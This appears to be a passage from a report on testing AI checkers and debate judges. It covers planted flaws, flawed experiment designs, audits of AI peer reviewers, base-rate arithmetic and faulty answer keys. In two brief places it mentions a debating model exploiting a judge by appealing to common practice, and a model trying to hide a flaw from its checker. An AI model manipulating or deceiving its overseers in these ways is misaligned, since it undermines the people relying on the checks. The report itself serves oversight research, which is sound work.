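The second step can make the third unnecessary. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims, so a critic that does no better than the judge is a good reason to stop. Only the debates themselves show whether the judge checks claims. For the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues sampled about 20 transcripts for each kind of right and wrong verdict and recorded whether the judge had worked something out independently or only cited the debaters.

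In these debates the proposer defends work it did not write, and it may do so less skilfully than it would defend its own. The test set should therefore include some questions the proposer itself answered wrongly.

Sorting the mistakes by type matters because the total can fall while one type remains as common as before. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, access to tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67 over 209 pairs of answers, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. A debate could likewise remove arithmetic errors but leave wrong assumptions in place.

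### Planting the flaws

To build a planted-flaw test, a person or a model inserts an error into sound work, and someone then confirms that the change makes the work wrong. The sound version stays in the test to measure false alarms.

Detecting the planted error should require knowledge of the subject. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that a checker can find a flipped sign through algebra, without understanding the physics. A formula applied outside the conditions where it holds is a better test. The source work should also be newer than the models' training data, so that the models cannot recognise it.

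The checker's instructions should not reveal that an error is present. Abram notes that a checker told to find the error is certain to have something to find, whereas a checker asked to review a paper must also decide whether to object. Such hints can affect people too. One clinician working for Recchia and colleagues agreed with a model's answers 69% of the time, but 58% after learning that the model usually got such questions wrong. The other clinicians' rates of agreement did not change.

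### Flawed solutions

FindTheFlaws contains five sets of questions with sound and flawed solutions. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, rewrote most of the drafts so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. For the programs, GPT-4 inserted a bug and test cases confirmed it. The medical flaws are mistakes GPT-4 had actually made rather than planted ones, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

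The table shows how o3-mini did. The last column gives the share of flawed solutions in which it also named the error the experts had identified.

| Type of work | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Right error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 98.9% | 23.2% | 74.7% |
| Medicine | 78.1% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Programs | 97.8% | 3.5% | not measured |

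On science, the checker scored very well in the first column, but it also rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, so some of its correct rejections probably came from a general tendency to reject solutions. The last column is a better measure of a critic, because a judge needs a specific error to check. The maximum score in that column is below 100%, since experts and models can describe the same error differently. Even a model given the right solution alongside the flawed one matched the experts' account only 74% of the time on science.

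Faulty reasoning is hardest to notice when it leads to the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that were right about whether a program worked but used bad reasoning. o3-mini identified the fault in 24% of them and human programmers in 26%. A judge may therefore accept a critic's bad argument because its verdict is right, and accuracy figures will not reveal the mistake to the user.

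o3-mini dates from early 2025, so its scores are out of date. The differences between fields are the more lasting lesson.

### Flawed experimental designs

Recognising a flaw in an experiment's design takes judgement, unlike recognising a wrong calculation. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs from highly rated machine-learning papers. For each pair, a model described a published experiment in about 1,000 words, planned one flaw, and changed about 2% of the text to introduce it. Further model calls confirmed that the description matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that the wording did not give the flaw away. The most common flaw, in 20.5% of the pairs, was a second difference between the conditions being compared, which made it impossible to tell which difference had caused the result.

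The models saw both designs and chose the sounder one, once in each order. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs (guessing would score 25%). It did much worse when it had to score each design without seeing the other, which is closer to a critic's real task, and gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time (guessing would score 50%). Every model tested this way was 4 to 19 points less accurate than when it saw both designs in a single order. A user should therefore build matched pairs but show a checker only one version at a time.

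Because the models always had to prefer one design, this test can't measure how often they raise false alarms. They often noticed the altered detail but still preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model objected to excluding failed runs when it read the sound design first, but praised the same exclusion when it read the sound design second. In a debate, a proposer could exploit the preference for common practice by replying that everybody in the field does it that way, so it is worth checking the transcripts for such replies.

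### Errors in whole papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. Each paper had one untouched copy and three copies with up to four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The table compares two of the twelve reviewers, GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions and Skepthical, the researchers' own system. In Skepthical, several models use computer algebra, run code and read the cited papers.

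| Type of error caught | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Inconsistent numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General faults | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Reviewers missed citation errors most often, since a paper rarely contains the evidence that it misreports a source. The models seem able to catch many of these errors from memory in machine-learning papers, but not in astrophysics papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics runs. If a field depends on outside sources, the procedure should require the checker to open them, not just allow it.

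The general faults show why a single detection rate can mislead. On the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers caught 71% of typos and other cosmetic faults, but only 45% of more serious ones, such as a conflict between a paper's methods and results. They caught 81% of blatant faults, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. A user should count errors that would change a conclusion separately from other errors.

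Zubeldia and colleagues also tested a simpler check, GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt. It caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is not significantly different from Skepthical. But 17% and 21% of the problems it reported in the untouched papers were clearly false, compared with 3% and 4% for Skepthical. Skepthical's more complex set-up mostly reduced false alarms, a benefit that would not show up in a comparison of detection rates alone.

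These percentages are shares of flags, not of papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three of the flags were clearly false. Ordinary papers evidently contain many small or arguable faults, so a user who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to define "sound" as free of errors that affect the conclusion. Flags about math were the least reliable. Across the main systems, 30% of math flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general faults.

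Models did most of the grading. One researcher graded the detections for a single paper by hand and agreed with the models 96% of the time, but nobody checked the models' grading of false alarms by hand.

### What the rates mean when flaws are rare

Half of the items in a test with planted flaws may be flawed, but the share is usually much smaller in real use. Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which are flawed, and the checker catches 60% of the flawed claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

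| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed claims | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags (24%) are correct. If half the claims in a test set were flawed, 86% of the same checker's flags would be correct, so the test would make the laboratory's staff far too confident in each flag. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because this checker scores 88.5% and one that never flagged anything would score 95%.

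The flags can still be useful. If staff investigate all 125, they find 30 flaws, or about one for every four investigations. The claims that pass are also somewhat safer to rely on, since 2.3% of them are flawed, compared with 5% of all claims.

When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms makes flags more reliable than raising the catch rate does. If the checker caught 90% of the flaws, 32% of its flags would point to real flaws. If it still caught 60% but wrongly flagged only 5% of sound claims, 39% would. To apply this calculation, a user needs to estimate how common flaws are by having experts examine a random sample of real claims.

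A small test leaves all these figures uncertain. For a score *p* on *n* items, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 75% accuracy on 200 items, the margin is 6 points either way, so the true accuracy could be between 69% and 81%. If only 100 of those items are sound, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% could mean a true rate between 4% and 16%. In the laboratory's 1,000 claims, the share of flags that are correct would then be between 16% and 44%.

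When two methods are tested on the same items, the difference in their accuracy comes only from the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose debate is right and the vote wrong on 24 of the 200 items, and the vote is right and debate wrong on 12. Debate leads by 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is also about 6 points, so the laboratory would need to test more items before paying for debate.

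### Unrepresentative flaws and wrong answer keys

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because they are usually in one place, whereas a natural flaw can affect a whole study or be an omission, such as a missing control group. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls from their test because there is no clear answer key for them. Ebadian and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as optimistic for real oversight. But the selection of test items can also make a test harder than real work, and Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy. Adding natural errors, from published corrections or the laboratory's own past mistakes, shows whether a particular test is easier or harder than real work. Neither planted nor natural errors show how the checker would do against a model trying to hide a flaw.

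The questions and the answer key can be faulty too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, so their grading key allows for the different conventions the models chose. With 50 questions, each mistake in the key moves a score by two percentage points.

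*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, in which faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases examined. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. Medicine has the same problem, as neither of two clinicians chose the official answer for 97 of the 319 medical questions in FindTheFlaws. Some of these questions may simply be hard, and some may reflect differences between British and American practice.

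Errors in an answer key are concentrated among the items that good checkers get wrong, so as a checker improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. Human reviewers of Tampered ML rejected 27 of 79 sampled pairs that three of the strongest models had all got wrong, but only 6 of 88 that at least two had got right. If the higher rejection rate holds across the benchmark, about 100 of its 290 hardest pairs do not contain a clear flaw.

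An expert should therefore re-examine every item on which a strong checker disagrees with the answer key, without knowing which answer is the checker's. The expert should also re-examine a random sample of the items on which the checker and the key agree, because reviewing disagreements alone can only raise the checker's score. Flagged errors need the same review because, as Abram observes, automatic scoring counts a real error that nobody planted as a false alarm. Debate can help find faulty items even where it does not improve verdicts. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to find programming problems whose tests did not match their instructions.

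### When no human knows the answer

Some of a judge's mistakes can be detected without an answer key. If a judge changes its verdict when the arguments swap places, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so its error rate is at least half its reversal rate. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Tampered ML imply that it reversed itself on about 46% of the pairs, so someone without the key could have concluded that its error rate was at least 23%. Its actual error rate was about 34%. This test can only rule judges out, because a judge that never reverses itself may still give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

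A user can also plant errors in work whose overall correctness nobody knows. If an engineer changes one figure in an unverified simulation report, the checker should object to the changed figure but not to the original one. This measures how well the checker finds that kind of error, but not whether the report is right. Abram suggests another test, using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, which a program can generate at increasing levels of difficulty. These problems show the difficulty at which a system starts to fail, but many questions in medicine or biology have no easily checked equivalent.

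For empirical claims, the best evidence comes from later results, such as a replication or the end of a trial. The user should record each verdict with its confidence and date before the result is known, then compare the two. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it accepted with 80% confidence will hold up. With 40 such results, the margin of error is still about 12 percentage points, so the record takes time to become useful.

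The follow-up should include a random sample of the claims the checker rejected, as with Co-Scientist's low-rated hypotheses. A claim that nobody has retracted should count as unresolved, not as correct. The models will also be out of date by the time the results arrive, and newer models may have been trained on those results. The record is therefore most useful where results come within weeks, as with chemical syntheses or tests on cells, and least useful for treatments whose effects take years to appear.
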